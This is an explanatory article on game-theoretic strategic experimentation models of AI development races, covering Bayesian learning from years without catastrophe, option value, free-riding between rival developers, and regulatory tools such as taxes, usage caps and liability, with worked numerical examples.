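# Strategic Experimentation Models of AI Races: How Rivals Learn About Catastrophe Risk

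## What situation do these models describe, and how does a player learn from nothing going wrong?

Strategic experimentation is a branch of game theory that studies players who must try something to learn whether it is any good, and who can watch one another try. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), it describes two rivals, either companies or countries, each building ever stronger systems. Stronger systems bring more money or power, but they may also be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and neither rival knows whether they are. In the simplest models, the rivals can find out only if one of them goes ahead and both see what happens.

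In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of several competing firms soon said they agreed (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). But each firm may expect its rival to press ahead if it slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster grows as the most capable system gets further ahead of a steadily advancing safety threshold, and both firms know exactly how fast it grows. A year without disaster is therefore just good luck, and they learn nothing from it. In strategic experimentation models, the players do not know whether the danger exists. That seems closer to the position of real developers, who still argue about it.

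### The two-armed bandit

The basic building block of these models is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the standard version, as Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) describe it in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, a gambler faces several machines that may pay out at different rates. A two-armed bandit has one lever that pays a known amount and another that pays an unknown amount, which the gambler can learn about only by pulling it. Each pull of the unknown lever gives the gambler a payoff now and information for later, so that lever can be worth trying even if it looks slightly worse today. *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) gives the example of choosing between a favourite restaurant and one that has just opened. The new restaurant may disappoint, but the diner can find out only by eating there.

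In an AI race, the safe action is to hold back, which has a known payoff, set to zero by convention. The risky action is to use or advance a technology that may be dangerous. The technology is either dangerous for everyone or safe for everyone, and players cannot tell which by inspecting it. Let p be the probability a player assigns to its being dangerous. If it is dangerous, each player taking the risky action creates a hazard λ per year of a breakdown, a harmful event that all players see. If it is safe, breakdowns never happen, so a single breakdown proves the technology is dangerous and p jumps to 1.

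As a running example, suppose that the risky action earns a player 1 a year and that players discount the future at 5% a year. If the technology is dangerous, λ is 0.1. A disaster costs the player who causes it 30 and permanently ends all risky use. A player certain of the danger would hold back, because the action earns 1 a year but carries an expected loss of 3 a year (a tenth of 30). A player certain of safety would continue forever, for income worth 1/0.05 = 20 today. The decision is hard for a player who is unsure. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real AI system.

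### What a quiet year teaches

Suppose that some time has passed and there has been no breakdown. How much should that reassure anyone?

Cut the time into very short slices of length dt. A dangerous technology gets through one slice without a breakdown with probability 1 − λdt. Multiplying these probabilities together over T years gives e^(−λT). A safe technology gets through the same T years with probability 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the new belief:

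p(T) = p·e^(−λT) / (1 − p + p·e^(−λT))

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety:

p(T)/(1 − p(T)) = e^(−λT) · p/(1 − p)

Exposure, T, is the total number of years of risky action so far, summed over all players. If no catastrophe has occurred in that time, the odds of danger are e^(−λT) times the initial odds, whatever those were.

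If λ = 0.1 and a player starts with p at 50%, the starting odds are 1. After five player-years without a breakdown, the odds are e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, so p is 0.61/1.61, or about 38%. After ten, the odds are about 0.37 and p is about 27%. The table extends this calculation and also covers a technology whose hazard, if it is dangerous, is ten times smaller.

| Quiet player-years | Belief in danger, λ = 0.1 | Belief in danger, λ = 0.01 |
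|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 38% | 49% |
| 10 | 27% | 48% |
| 20 | 12% | 45% |
| 40 | 2% | 40% |

The right-hand column is the worrying one. How much a player learns from a decade without a breakdown depends on how likely a breakdown would have been if the danger were real. If the danger strikes once in a hundred player-years, the player learns very little. The rule also assumes the player knows λ. A player who was unsure of λ would treat quiet years as strong evidence against frequent dangers but very weak evidence against rare ones, so their remaining fear would increasingly be of rare disasters. If those are also the largest, a clean record is the weakest evidence against the dangers that would do the most harm.

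Even at λ = 0.1, a dangerous technology has a 37% chance of passing ten player-years without incident, so a clean record is less reassuring than it may look. Without a breakdown, the belief p that the technology is dangerous falls at the rate λp(1 − p) per player-year. That is 2.5 percentage points at p = 50% but only about half a point at p = 5%, and the decline keeps slowing as p approaches zero, which it never reaches.

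Before the trial begins, a player also cannot count on being reassured by it. If p starts at 50%, the next five player-years bring about a 20% chance of a breakdown, which would raise p to 100%, and about an 80% chance of no breakdown, which would lower it to 38%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average to 50%, the value p started at.

### Why a race is a game

If each rival learned only from its own machine, there would be two separate bandit problems, and each player's T would contain only its own years. In a race the problems are linked, most simply because each player also learns from the other's experience. When both players take the risky action for five calendar years, exposure is ten player-years, and both players' beliefs end at 27% instead of the 38% each would reach alone. When only one of them does, both end at 38%, including the one that ran no risk. *Breakdowns*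 (Keller and Rady, 2015) gives a real example of learning from a rival in the aircraft industry. Lithium-ion batteries came under suspicion after a series of fires on Boeing's 787 Dreamliners, and Airbus went back to the older nickel–cadmium type for its own A350.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analysed a game in which players learn from one another like this. They found that players experiment too little because they free-ride, holding back to learn from a rival's risk-taking without taking risks themselves. They also showed, in a lemma, that as long as no news arrives, the total experimentation needed to move from one belief to another depends only on the two beliefs and the arrival rate of news. In the running example, going from 50% to 27% takes ten player-years. One player needs a decade to supply them and two players need five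 years, so speed brings knowledge sooner but doesn't make any player-year more informative.

Adding the players' experience together in this way assumes that each player sees what the other does and what results, and that the rivals' systems are either all dangerous or all safe. These assumptions may not hold in an AI race. Keller and Rady (2020) point out in *Undiscounted Bandit Games* that effects are no longer proportional to total experimentation when the players' risky options are only imperfectly correlated. If a rival trains its systems quite differently, five years without a catastrophe at its laboratory provide less evidence about a player's own systems than five such years at the player's own laboratory would.

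In the original bandit games, one player's action affects the other only by changing what the other knows. Players in an AI race affect each other in at least two more ways. First, a rival's disaster may do harm far beyond the rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, as a contest in which the catastrophe falls on every player, including one that waited. Second, a player that waits may lose the prize. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms deploy AI too early, because moving first has an advantage, or too late, because they can learn from a rival's experiment. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a large enough market race even though achieving artificial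 general intelligence has negative expected value for them.

### Good news and bad news

Most early work on these games studied what economists call good-news models, in which a success proves that the technology is good. Keller and colleagues give the example of health authorities trying a new drug that is either highly effective or useless. The first cure proves that the drug works, and every authority adopts it. Until then, each month without a cure makes them all more pessimistic. Oil companies drilling at a virgin site are in the same position. In a bad-news model, a breakdown proves that the technology is bad, so players become more optimistic the longer they go without one.

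Both kinds fit into one formula, as Hörner and Skrzypacz show. Suppose a safe technology produces conclusive successes at rate g and a dangerous one produces conclusive breakdowns at rate λ. The chance of T quiet player-years is then e^(−gT) if the technology is safe and e^(−λT) if it is dangerous, so quiet multiplies the odds of danger by e^((g−λ)T). Quiet therefore lowers p, the probability of danger, when λ is greater than g, and raises it when λ is less than g.

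Catastrophe belongs to the bad-news kind because g is, for practical purposes, zero. A dangerous AI system could deliver a profitable product or a year of satisfied customers as well as a safe one could, so these successes cannot show that a disaster will never come, while a disaster would immediately show that it can. An exception would be a mathematical proof of safety or a test that only a safe system could pass. If researchers could expect such a result soon, years of waiting without one should make everyone more worried. The models of catastrophe risk leave this possibility out, so until a disaster happens, their players can learn only from its absence.

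Hörner and Skrzypacz note that with good news, experimentation stops unless a success arrives, whereas with bad news it continues forever unless a breakdown occurs. A player who is willing to take the risk today and gets through the year will be more willing next year, so only the disaster itself would give that player a reason to stop. A player who is too pessimistic to take the risk at the start gets no evidence from holding back, and so stays just as pessimistic unless a rival takes the risk and survives.

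### Where the models come from

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extended the bandit problem from one player to many. Its risky lever pays a continuous, noisy stream, so good and bad news both arrive gradually. Information is a public good, which tempts players to let others produce it. Bolton and Harris also identified an opposing force, the encouragement effect, in which a player takes more risk than it would alone because doing so leads others to add to the shared information sooner. Keller, Rady and Cripps replaced the noisy stream with rare lump-sum successes, any one of which proves that the risky lever is good. This made the model simple enough to solve exactly, but it removed the encouragement effect, since a player who has had a success has nothing left to learn from others. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) studies successes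 that are suggestive but not conclusive. In 2015, Keller and Rady turned to breakdowns, the version closest to catastrophe, and found that the results do not simply mirror those for good news. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have nothing to learn, but Fudenberg and Koh name the games of Bolton and Harris and of Keller, Rady and Cripps as its closest formal relatives.

### What counts as a solution

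Each player's best action now depends on what its rival will do later, so economists solve for both plans at once. The usual solution is a Markov perfect equilibrium. In *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, Maskin and Tirole (2001) informally define a Markov strategy as one that depends only on past events that still matter for payoffs. In a bandit game, the belief p sums up all such events. A player whose belief is 27% faces the same future whether it ran the ten quiet years itself or watched its rival run them. A Markov strategy is then a rule that assigns an action to each belief, such as "take the risky action whenever p is below 40%". A set of such rules, one for each player, is a Markov perfect equilibrium if no player could gain at any belief by departing from its rule while the others follow theirs.

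Restricting players to Markov strategies keeps the mathematics manageable, but it excludes much of what rivals actually do. A player cannot, for example, hold back for as long as its rival does and race if the rival breaks ranks, because that strategy depends on who did what and not only on p. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that when players may respond to a departure from the agreed path, fully efficient equilibria exist in the bad-news case, where Markov strategies lead to too little experimentation. That finding covers players who affect each other only through information, and it may not hold when they share harm or compete for a prize for being first. Still, when a Markov equilibrium shows rivals handling a risk badly, some of the failure may come from the restriction, which prevents them from enforcing an agreement.

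## When should a single actor take a risk it does not yet understand?

Knowing what a player would do alone helps show how rivalry changes its behavior. This section removes the rival from the running example but keeps the income of 1 a year, the 5% discount rate, the hazard of 0.1 and the loss of 30.

### The lone actor's cutoff

Suppose the actor plans to take the risky action until a breakdown occurs. If the technology is safe, this plan is worth 1/0.05 = 20. If it is dangerous, each year brings an income of 1 and an expected loss of 3, a net −2, but only for as long as no breakdown has happened. The 10% yearly chance that the plan ends reduces the weight of later years just as discounting does, so the two rates add up to 15%, and the plan is worth −2/0.15, or about −13.3. At belief p, its value is

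V(p) = 20(1 − p) − 13.3p = 20 − 33.3p

This is positive whenever p is below 60%, so the lone actor's cutoff is 60%. An actor that considered only the current year would compare an income of 1 with an expected loss of 3p, so its cutoff would be 33%.

When the probability that the technology is dangerous is between 33% and 60%, the actor expects to lose from this year's activity but goes ahead because it can quit after a breakdown. If it had to carry on, a dangerous technology would cause another breakdown every ten years on average, and so would be worth −2/0.05 = −40 to the actor. The actor would then break even at 20/60, or 33%, which is also where the short-sighted actor stops. The right to quit therefore accounts for the whole gap between 33% and 60%. Economists call the value of such a right its option value. At p = 50%, the option value is 13.3, which turns an expected loss of 10 into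 an expected gain of 3.3.

The same calculation works for any income b, loss D and discount rate r, provided a dangerous technology loses money on average. Writing p* for the cutoff, the odds at which the actor stops are

p*/(1 − p*) = (1 + λ/r) · b/(λD − b)

The last factor is the odds at which the short-sighted actor stops, here 0.5. Being able to quit multiplies these odds by 1 + λ/r, here 3, which raises the cutoff to odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

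### Why it never stops early

A lone actor in effect decides only once, at the start, whether to take the risk. If it initially puts the probability of danger at 50%, its plan is worth 3.3. That probability falls to 38% after five years without a catastrophe and 27% after ten, while the plan's value rises to 7.4 and then 11, so the actor has more and more reason to continue. An actor that starts above 60% never takes the risk, so it never gets the evidence that could change its mind.

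At p = 50%, a five-year trial that ends whatever happens is worth about −1.3, because the actor takes a risk to gain information and then doesn't use it. When p is above 60%, a trial of any length has a negative expected value, even if the actor can continue afterwards.

Under this policy, if the technology is dangerous, the actor will eventually cause a disaster, because nothing else makes it stop. An actor that initially sees a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous therefore accepts an even chance of eventual disaster. It is willing to do so partly because the disaster, if it comes, is on average ten years away, and discounting reduces a loss of 30 to an expected present value of 20.

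### When nobody is left to learn the lesson

The equations do not change if the breakdown is a terminal catastrophe, a disaster after which nobody can act on what it revealed. In the equations, risky use ends after a breakdown and the actor gets nothing from then on, whether it chose to stop or no longer exists. If the figure of 30 covers everything lost, the cutoff is still 60%.

The explanation for the cutoff does change. An actor that survives a disaster can use what it has learned to avoid the next one, but after a terminal catastrophe that knowledge has no use. In the terminal case, the actor is relying on the fact that the loss can happen only once, so the cutoff depends on how large that loss is. If the loss is 300 instead of 30, the cutoff drops to 9%, and at 3,000 it is about 1%.

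The effect of patience also depends on whether the catastrophe is a setback or terminal. With a fixed loss of 30, lowering an actor's discount rate from 5% a year to 1% makes it bolder, raising its cutoff from 60% to 85%, because the long income from a safe technology counts for more. But a terminal catastrophe destroys a future whose value also depends on the discount rate. Suppose the 30 is the value, at 5%, of losing 1.5 a year forever. At 1%, that stream is worth 150, and the cutoff falls from 60% to 44%. People who care a lot about the distant future could thus reasonably favour more risk than others if they expect a setback, and less if they expect a terminal catastrophe.

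Engineers may also learn how to fix the fault after a survivable disaster, a possibility the running example excludes. If a breakdown always led to a safe version worth 20 from then on, a dangerous technology would be worth 0 instead of −13.3, and the actor would go ahead unless it was certain the technology was dangerous. Much ordinary engineering works roughly this way, but a terminal catastrophe would leave nobody to make the repairs.

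Finally, the actor in the example bears the whole loss. If the actor loses 30 and everyone else loses another 270, the actor's own cutoff remains 60%, but a hypothetical planner who counts everyone's gains and losses would stop at 9%.

### How fast should a whole economy adopt?

The lone actor either goes ahead or holds back, but an economy can adopt a new technology in some sectors and not others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how quickly a planner should let such a technology spread.

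In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may have seriously harmful uses. If it does, a disaster that reveals them arrives at rate λ. From then on, any sector still using the new technology suffers annual damage equal to δ times the technology's productivity, where δ differs by sector, so a more capable technology does more harm. Each sector already using the technology when the disaster happens has a probability η of being unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

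Leaving out a term for how well the technology suits each sector, the planner adopts it in a sector when

Q_N − Q_O > pλη · [Q_O/(r − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(r − g_N)]

Q is a technology's productivity and g is its growth rate, with N for new and O for old. The left side is the extra output the sector gains now. On the right, pλη is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and traps the sector. The bracket is the loss to a trapped sector, which equals the old technology's output plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output.

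Because η multiplies the entire right side, reversibility has a large effect on the planner's decision. If every sector could switch back at once, the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive, however likely a disaster was. This result depends on the model's assumption that all the damage comes from continued use of the technology and none from the disaster itself. In the running example, by contrast, the loss of 30 occurs at the moment of the breakdown, and quitting afterwards cannot recover it. Being able to switch off a technology therefore protects much better against harm that builds up than against harm that arrives all at once.

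When some sectors would be trapped, the planner starts with those where damage would be lowest and adds others as p falls. Adoption is typically convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. Expected damage is proportional to p, so each time p halves, the planner can tolerate roughly twice as much damage. Once p is small, it halves at fairly regular intervals, and each halving brings in a wider band of sectors than the last. An appendix to the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), shows that learning can instead make adoption slow down over time when sectors differ in how productive the technology makes them.

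### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

The most surprising result is that if damage is large and rises with capability, the planner should eventually spread a faster-growing technology more slowly. Faster growth makes a trapped sector's damage grow faster too. It also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small share of them. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

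In the working paper's numerical example, the new technology has a 20% initial chance of being dangerous. If it is, disaster comes after 20 years on average. Half of all sectors cannot switch back, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, the discount rate is 4%, and the old technology grows at 2% a year. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Their adoption rule also gives the earlier stages of adoption from the same inputs.

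| Growth of the new technology | First sectors adopt | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

Adoption of the faster technology starts sooner, because its productivity lead is worth having earlier, but the technology takes far longer to reach the sectors where it could do the most harm. The slower technology is in use everywhere by the time p has fallen from 20% to about 3%, while the faster one is not in use everywhere until p is close to 1%.

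These dates depend on inputs that Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge are hugely uncertain. Whether faster growth weakens or strengthens the case for adoption also depends on their assumptions about damage. Their appendix shows that faster growth strengthens the case if a disaster does the same amount of harm however capable the technology is. The same happens in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. So the argument for slowing down a fast-improving technology applies only where greater capability also means greater harm. That seems true of cyberattacks, but less obviously true of exam cheating.

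### Does waiting teach anything?

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner can learn just by letting time pass, because their model assumes that the disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They defend this assumption as a simplification and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. By contrast, the lone actor in the bandit problem learns nothing if it holds back.

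*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much this difference matters. In its model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Adoption brings a benefit b per unit and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the planner learns this after the first period with a probability equal to the share of AI adopted, so full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful and zero adoption reveals nothing.

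If the planner can withdraw AI after bad news, it should adopt fully whenever

p ≤ (1 + β)b/(d + βb)

where β is the weight it gives to the second period. (The manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but solving the payoff given in its proof yields a plus.) With the running example's yearly figures, a benefit of 1 and an expected loss of 3, and with β at 0.95, the cutoff is 49%. A planner that looked only at the first period would stop at 33%. This is the lone actor's option value again, in a world with only one further period in which to use it.

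If the planner cannot withdraw AI, full adoption makes sense only when p is below about 20%. Above that, partial adoption is better, and when p is 33%, the planner should adopt AI in roughly half the economy. Very little adoption produces very little news about harm, but that news can help only the part of the economy that has not yet adopted AI, so under full adoption it comes too late.

Gans also considers learning in a laboratory, where researchers may find the harm without anyone adopting AI. The table compares what planners do in the first period with what they would do if they expected to learn nothing. A planner is optimistic if it would adopt AI even without learning, and pessimistic otherwise.

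| How harm comes to light | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | More adoption | Less by an optimist; possibly more by a pessimist |
| In a laboratory | No change | Less by an optimist; no change by a pessimist |

People who want to wait until researchers understand AI's harms assume that waiting will help. Gans doubts this for harms that depend on how people respond, such as those of a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short test and changes behaviour once millions use it. But his case for faster adoption requires that people can see the harm while they can still withdraw the technology. This is often plausible for the harms he has in mind, which are lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. A terminal catastrophe, by definition, can't meet that requirement. Laboratory evidence of such a danger would be extremely valuable, because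 no other evidence could warn people without a disaster happening first.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree

A planner is a useful benchmark, but companies make most of these decisions. The firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model share the planner's belief p but count only the damage they suffer themselves, so they adopt too early. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For instance, a social media platform that could profit from disinformation that does great harm to democracy would be among the first to adopt when it should be among the last.

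A tax on each sector, equal to the expected damage its firms ignore, would correct this. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the tax eventually shrinks to zero only if λ is greater than the technology's growth rate. Otherwise, the potential damage grows faster than the estimated probability of a disaster falls during years without one. If a government cannot set a separate tax for each sector, barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a chosen date can still be better than no regulation.

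Taxes work less well when firms and governments disagree about the danger. The preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that is more optimistic than society and remains so after learning that society disagrees. Making such a developer pay for any harm it causes may achieve very little. In the running example, suppose society puts p at 70% and the developer puts it at 20%. Even if the developer must pay the full 30 after a disaster, it goes ahead because its estimate is well below its cutoff of 60%.

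A tax paid in advance could work in principle, but the regulator would have to set it higher for more optimistic developers. Developers would then have a reason to pretend to be worried.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that limiting quantities works better. If expected harm is high, the regulator caps the number of users in a first-stage test, then decides from the results whether to approve the system or order its withdrawal. The cap holds back every developer equally, so the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. As an example, they cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before wider deployment.

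If release is irreversible, the solution has no test stage. Test results would arrive too late to matter, so the regulator allows a release only when its expected benefits exceed its expected harm to everyone. This is the same rule that gave the short-sighted actor a cutoff of 33%, and it is right here because there is no option to quit.

The case for caps depends on judging outcomes by society's beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right instead, a cap delays benefits for nothing. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides disagree little. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models competing research paths and also finds that liability outperforms restrictions set in advance in many scenarios. But liability is weaker against very large harms because a firm cannot pay more than it has, and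 after a terminal catastrophe there would be no court to impose it.

### Learning when a single error is irreparable

Computer scientists who design learning algorithms face a version of the lone actor's problem. Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every option at least once, which is reckless unless later gains can make up for any early loss.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a program that receives tasks one at a time and either acts or abstains. If it abstains, it earns zero reward and learns nothing about what acting would have earned. If it acts, it earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the possible loss grows as tasks become less like the ones it already handles well. They prove that if extremely unfamiliar tasks turn up often enough, a program that always acts on its first task can have an infinite expected loss compared with the best choice.

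Caution cannot solve every case either. If every task is very unfamiliar, the program can learn whether acting is profitable or ruinous only by acting, and Liaw and Plaut show that no algorithm can then guarantee that its average shortfall shrinks towards zero. Their own algorithm acts only on tasks that are reasonably familiar and where the evidence so far does not show harm. For any fixed mix of tasks, its average shortfall does shrink towards zero over time. The algorithm assumes that acting is beneficial on the most familiar tasks and that similar tasks have similar results, which lets it start somewhere safe and work outwards in small steps. The lone actor in the running example cannot do this, because it has only one risky action and cannot take it gradually.

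## When does a player wait and learn from a rival's risk-taking?

Unlike a lone actor, a player with a rival can hold back and still learn. In *Breakdowns*, Keller and Rady work out when players hold back, assuming that each is harmed only by its own breakdowns. Their simplest case, in which one breakdown proves the technology dangerous, matches the running example with a second, identical player added.

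### What would be best for the pair

Start with a planner who wants the highest total payoff for the two players. Suppose both take the risky action until either has a breakdown, and then both stop for good. If the technology is safe, each player gets 20, as before. If it is dangerous, each still loses 2 a year on average, but the plan now has a 20% yearly chance of ending instead of 10%, because either player's breakdown ends it. Adding the 5% discount rate gives −2/0.25, so a dangerous technology is worth −8 to each player, compared with −13.3 to a lone actor. At belief p, the plan is worth

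V(p) = 20(1 − p) − 8p = 20 − 28p

to each player. This is positive up to 71%, whereas the lone actor stopped at 60%. A cooperating pair would therefore take a risk that neither member would take alone, because only one of them suffers the disaster and both learn from it.

Keller and Rady show that the planner never does better by sending one player ahead while the other waits than by having both take the risk or neither. A year of risk-taking brings the same expected loss and the same information whichever player does it, so if one player's risk-taking is worthwhile, the other's is too.

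### Where rivals match the planner

Now let each player decide for itself. Suppose the rival is already taking the risk full-time, and a player is considering whether to join in or hold back for a while. Joining in costs it 3p − 1 a year on average, the expected loss from its own breakdowns minus the income. In return it gets information, which is useful only if the technology is dangerous. In that case its own activity has a 10% yearly chance of producing the breakdown that ends a plan worth −8 to it. The information is therefore worth 0.8p a year, and joining in pays as long as

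0.8p ≥ 3p − 1

which holds up to a belief of 45%. The rival gains another 0.8p from the same information, but the player ignores that. The planner counts both gains, and 1.6p covers the cost up to 71%.

| Who decides | Yearly value placed on the information from one player's risk-taking | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| A short-sighted actor | 0 | 33% |
| A player whose rival is already taking the risk | 0.8p | 45% |
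| A lone actor | 1.33p | 60% |
| A planner for the pair | 1.6p | 71% |

If players put the probability of danger at 45% or less, both take the risk full-time in every Markov perfect equilibrium, as the planner would want. Free-riding is therefore a problem only among players who think the danger fairly likely. Two firms that put it at 20% would both take the risk, and neither would gain by waiting to learn from the other.

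The cutoffs are easier to compare as odds. With N players, income b, loss D and discount rate r, Keller and Rady's formulas become

planner: p/(1 − p) = (1 + Nλ/r) · b/(λD − b)

all players in equilibrium: p/(1 − p) = (1 + λ/(r + (N − 1)λ)) · b/(λD − b)

The second is the lone actor's formula with (N − 1)λ added to the discount rate. Active rivals affect a player's decision as greater impatience would, because their breakdowns may settle the question before its own activity does. More rivals therefore widen the gap between what is best for the group and what its members will do. With ten players, the planner would have everyone take the risk up to 91%, but in equilibrium they all do so only up to 36%.

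### Why two rivals can learn more slowly than one

Above 45%, each player would rather the other took the risk. But below 60%, a player would want to go ahead alone if the rival never did, so both waiting forever cannot be an equilibrium between 45% and 60% either. Keller and Rady allow players to divide their effort, for instance by using the risky technology in only some of their operations. They find a single symmetric equilibrium, in which each player puts just enough effort into the risky technology to leave the other indifferent between joining in and waiting.

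That share of effort follows from the player's value. If a player is indifferent, the information from a full year of risk-taking must be worth exactly what it costs, 3p − 1. A player that holds back completely lives off the information its rival supplies, which is worth k(3p − 1) a year if the rival puts a share k of its effort into the risky action. This yearly benefit must equal the 5% return on the player's value, so

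k = 0.05 · V(p)/(3p − 1)

Solving for V gives the figures below for the running example.

| Belief in danger | Effort each rival puts into the risky action | Value to each rival | Value to each if they cooperated | Value to a lone actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 100% | 7.4 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 59% | 5.9 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 55% | 32% | 4.2 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 15% | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 65% | 2% | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0 |
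| 70% | 0% | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The effort drops to zero at about 66%. Below that, each player is better off than it would be alone, despite the free-riding. But between about 51% and 60%, the two rivals together take less risk than one lone actor would. If the belief starts just below 60% and no breakdown occurs, a cooperating pair would bring it down to 45% in about three years and a lone actor in about six. Two rivals would need about eight, because each hopes the other will do more.

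### Why anyone starts above 60%

In the symmetric equilibrium, players also take some risk between 60% and 66%, where a lone actor would take none. This is Bolton and Harris's encouragement effect. Although a rival's risk-taking now makes a player want to take less risk, the prospect of the rival taking risks later makes the player want to take more.

Suppose both players believe there is a 62% chance that the technology is dangerous. A lone actor that went ahead would expect to lose about 0.7. Now suppose a player goes first, knowing that its rival will join in once nearly seven years without a breakdown have lowered that estimate to 45%. After the rival joins, a dangerous technology would be worth −8 to the first player instead of −13.3, because the rival might be the one to discover the danger. This turns the first player's expected loss of 0.7 into an expected gain of about 0.5.

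Free-riding is still the stronger effect, since the rivals stop at 66% and the planner at 71%. But Keller and Rady argue that learning from each other would lead aircraft makers to start trying lithium-ion batteries sooner, even with no advantage in being first. In an AI race, then, early risk-taking by a pessimistic firm would not prove that it was racing for a prize, because it might be trying to encourage its competitors to experiment too.

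### When the free-rider does worse

Players can also take turns, with one taking all the risk while the other waits. Keller and Rady construct a family of such equilibria. In the most unequal of them, the player that waits when beliefs are pessimistic does worse than the one that takes the risk.

In the running example, suppose players A and B start with a belief of 65%. As long as no breakdown occurs, A takes the risk alone for about eight months, until the belief falls to 63%. B then takes the risk alone for about seven years, until the belief falls to 45% and A rejoins. At the start, A's position is worth 2.5 and B's is worth nothing.

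B gets a free ride while the technology looks most dangerous, but its only reward is a turn at running the risk itself. At 63%, the prospect of running that risk alone for seven years is worth exactly zero to B, so B gains nothing from A's eight months of testing. A tests for only those eight months and then has a long free ride. If A refused to start, B would not start either, and A would get nothing.

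A takes the risk, then waits, then takes it again as the belief falls. Keller and colleagues found that when players learn from good news, no equilibrium has every player following a simple cutoff. The same result holds for breakdowns, and A's strategy fits it. If A acted only below some fixed belief, B would sometimes gain by acting above it.

The players can share the burden more evenly by swapping roles more often. However they divide it, turn-taking keeps one player active up to a belief of about 70% in the running example, compared with 66% in the symmetric equilibrium. At a belief of 60%, turn-taking is worth an average of 2.7 per player, compared with 2.4 in the symmetric equilibrium. At 50%, it is worth less, 5.7 compared with 5.9, because only one player is active when it would be better to have two. The theory does not determine which equilibrium real rivals would settle on or who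 would have to go first, so its predictions at these beliefs are much weaker than below 45%.

### When free information backfires

Keller and Rady find that free information sometimes leaves rivals worse off, though it never harms a lone decision-maker, who can always ignore it. Suppose both players put the danger at 55% and are playing the symmetric equilibrium when they are offered a free test that is equally likely to move both their beliefs to 50% or to 60%. Each player's position is worth 4.22 without the test and an average of 4.13 with it, so both would turn it down.

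A player cannot ignore this information, because its rival will act on it. The loss from the rival's changed behaviour outweighs the player's gain from choosing better, but only when the evidence is weak. If the players believe there is a 55% chance of danger, a test that settled the question would be worth 9 to each of them, because there is a 45% chance of safety, which would bring an income worth 20. Watching the rival take the risk is always worthwhile too, since it might reveal the danger outright.

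A steady supply of outside information has a related effect. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, Keller and Rady give the players a continuous free signal of the same kind that their own risk-taking produces, and assume that they do not discount the future. How much risk a player takes then depends on a simple ratio: what it would gain per year from knowing the truth, divided by what it expects to lose per year by acting now. In the running example this is

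(1 − p)/(3p − 1)

which equals 0.5 at a belief of 60%. When two players each divide their effort, each puts a share into the risky action equal to this ratio minus the strength of the free signal. If the signal is a tenth as informative as one player working full-time, each puts in 40%. If it is twice as strong, each puts in 30%.

The two players together then cut back by 20 percentage points in response to a signal that grew by only 10, so they learn more slowly than before. That may be worthwhile if the technology could cause a catastrophe, since harmless research has replaced dangerous experience. But if someone funds such research to speed up learning, firms will probably experiment less themselves. The encouragement effect also disappears in this version, because players who do not discount the future do not care how soon their rival's information arrives.

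### When a breakdown is not proof

In the second half of *Breakdowns*, Keller and Rady assume that safe technologies also break down, but at a lower rate, λ₀, so an accident raises the probability of danger without proving it. Each breakdown multiplies the odds of danger by λ/λ₀. Years without a breakdown reduce those odds at the rate λ − λ₀, more slowly than they would if safe technologies never failed.

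Suppose a safe technology in the running example breaks down once every 50 player-years. It then earns 0.4 a year after average losses, and any breakdown multiplies the odds of danger by five. A cooperating pair that put the probability of danger at 5% would raise its estimate to 21% after an accident and carry on, while a pair that started at 20% would raise its estimate to 56% and stop. Whether an accident ends a programme therefore depends on how confident the players had become beforehand that the technology was safe.

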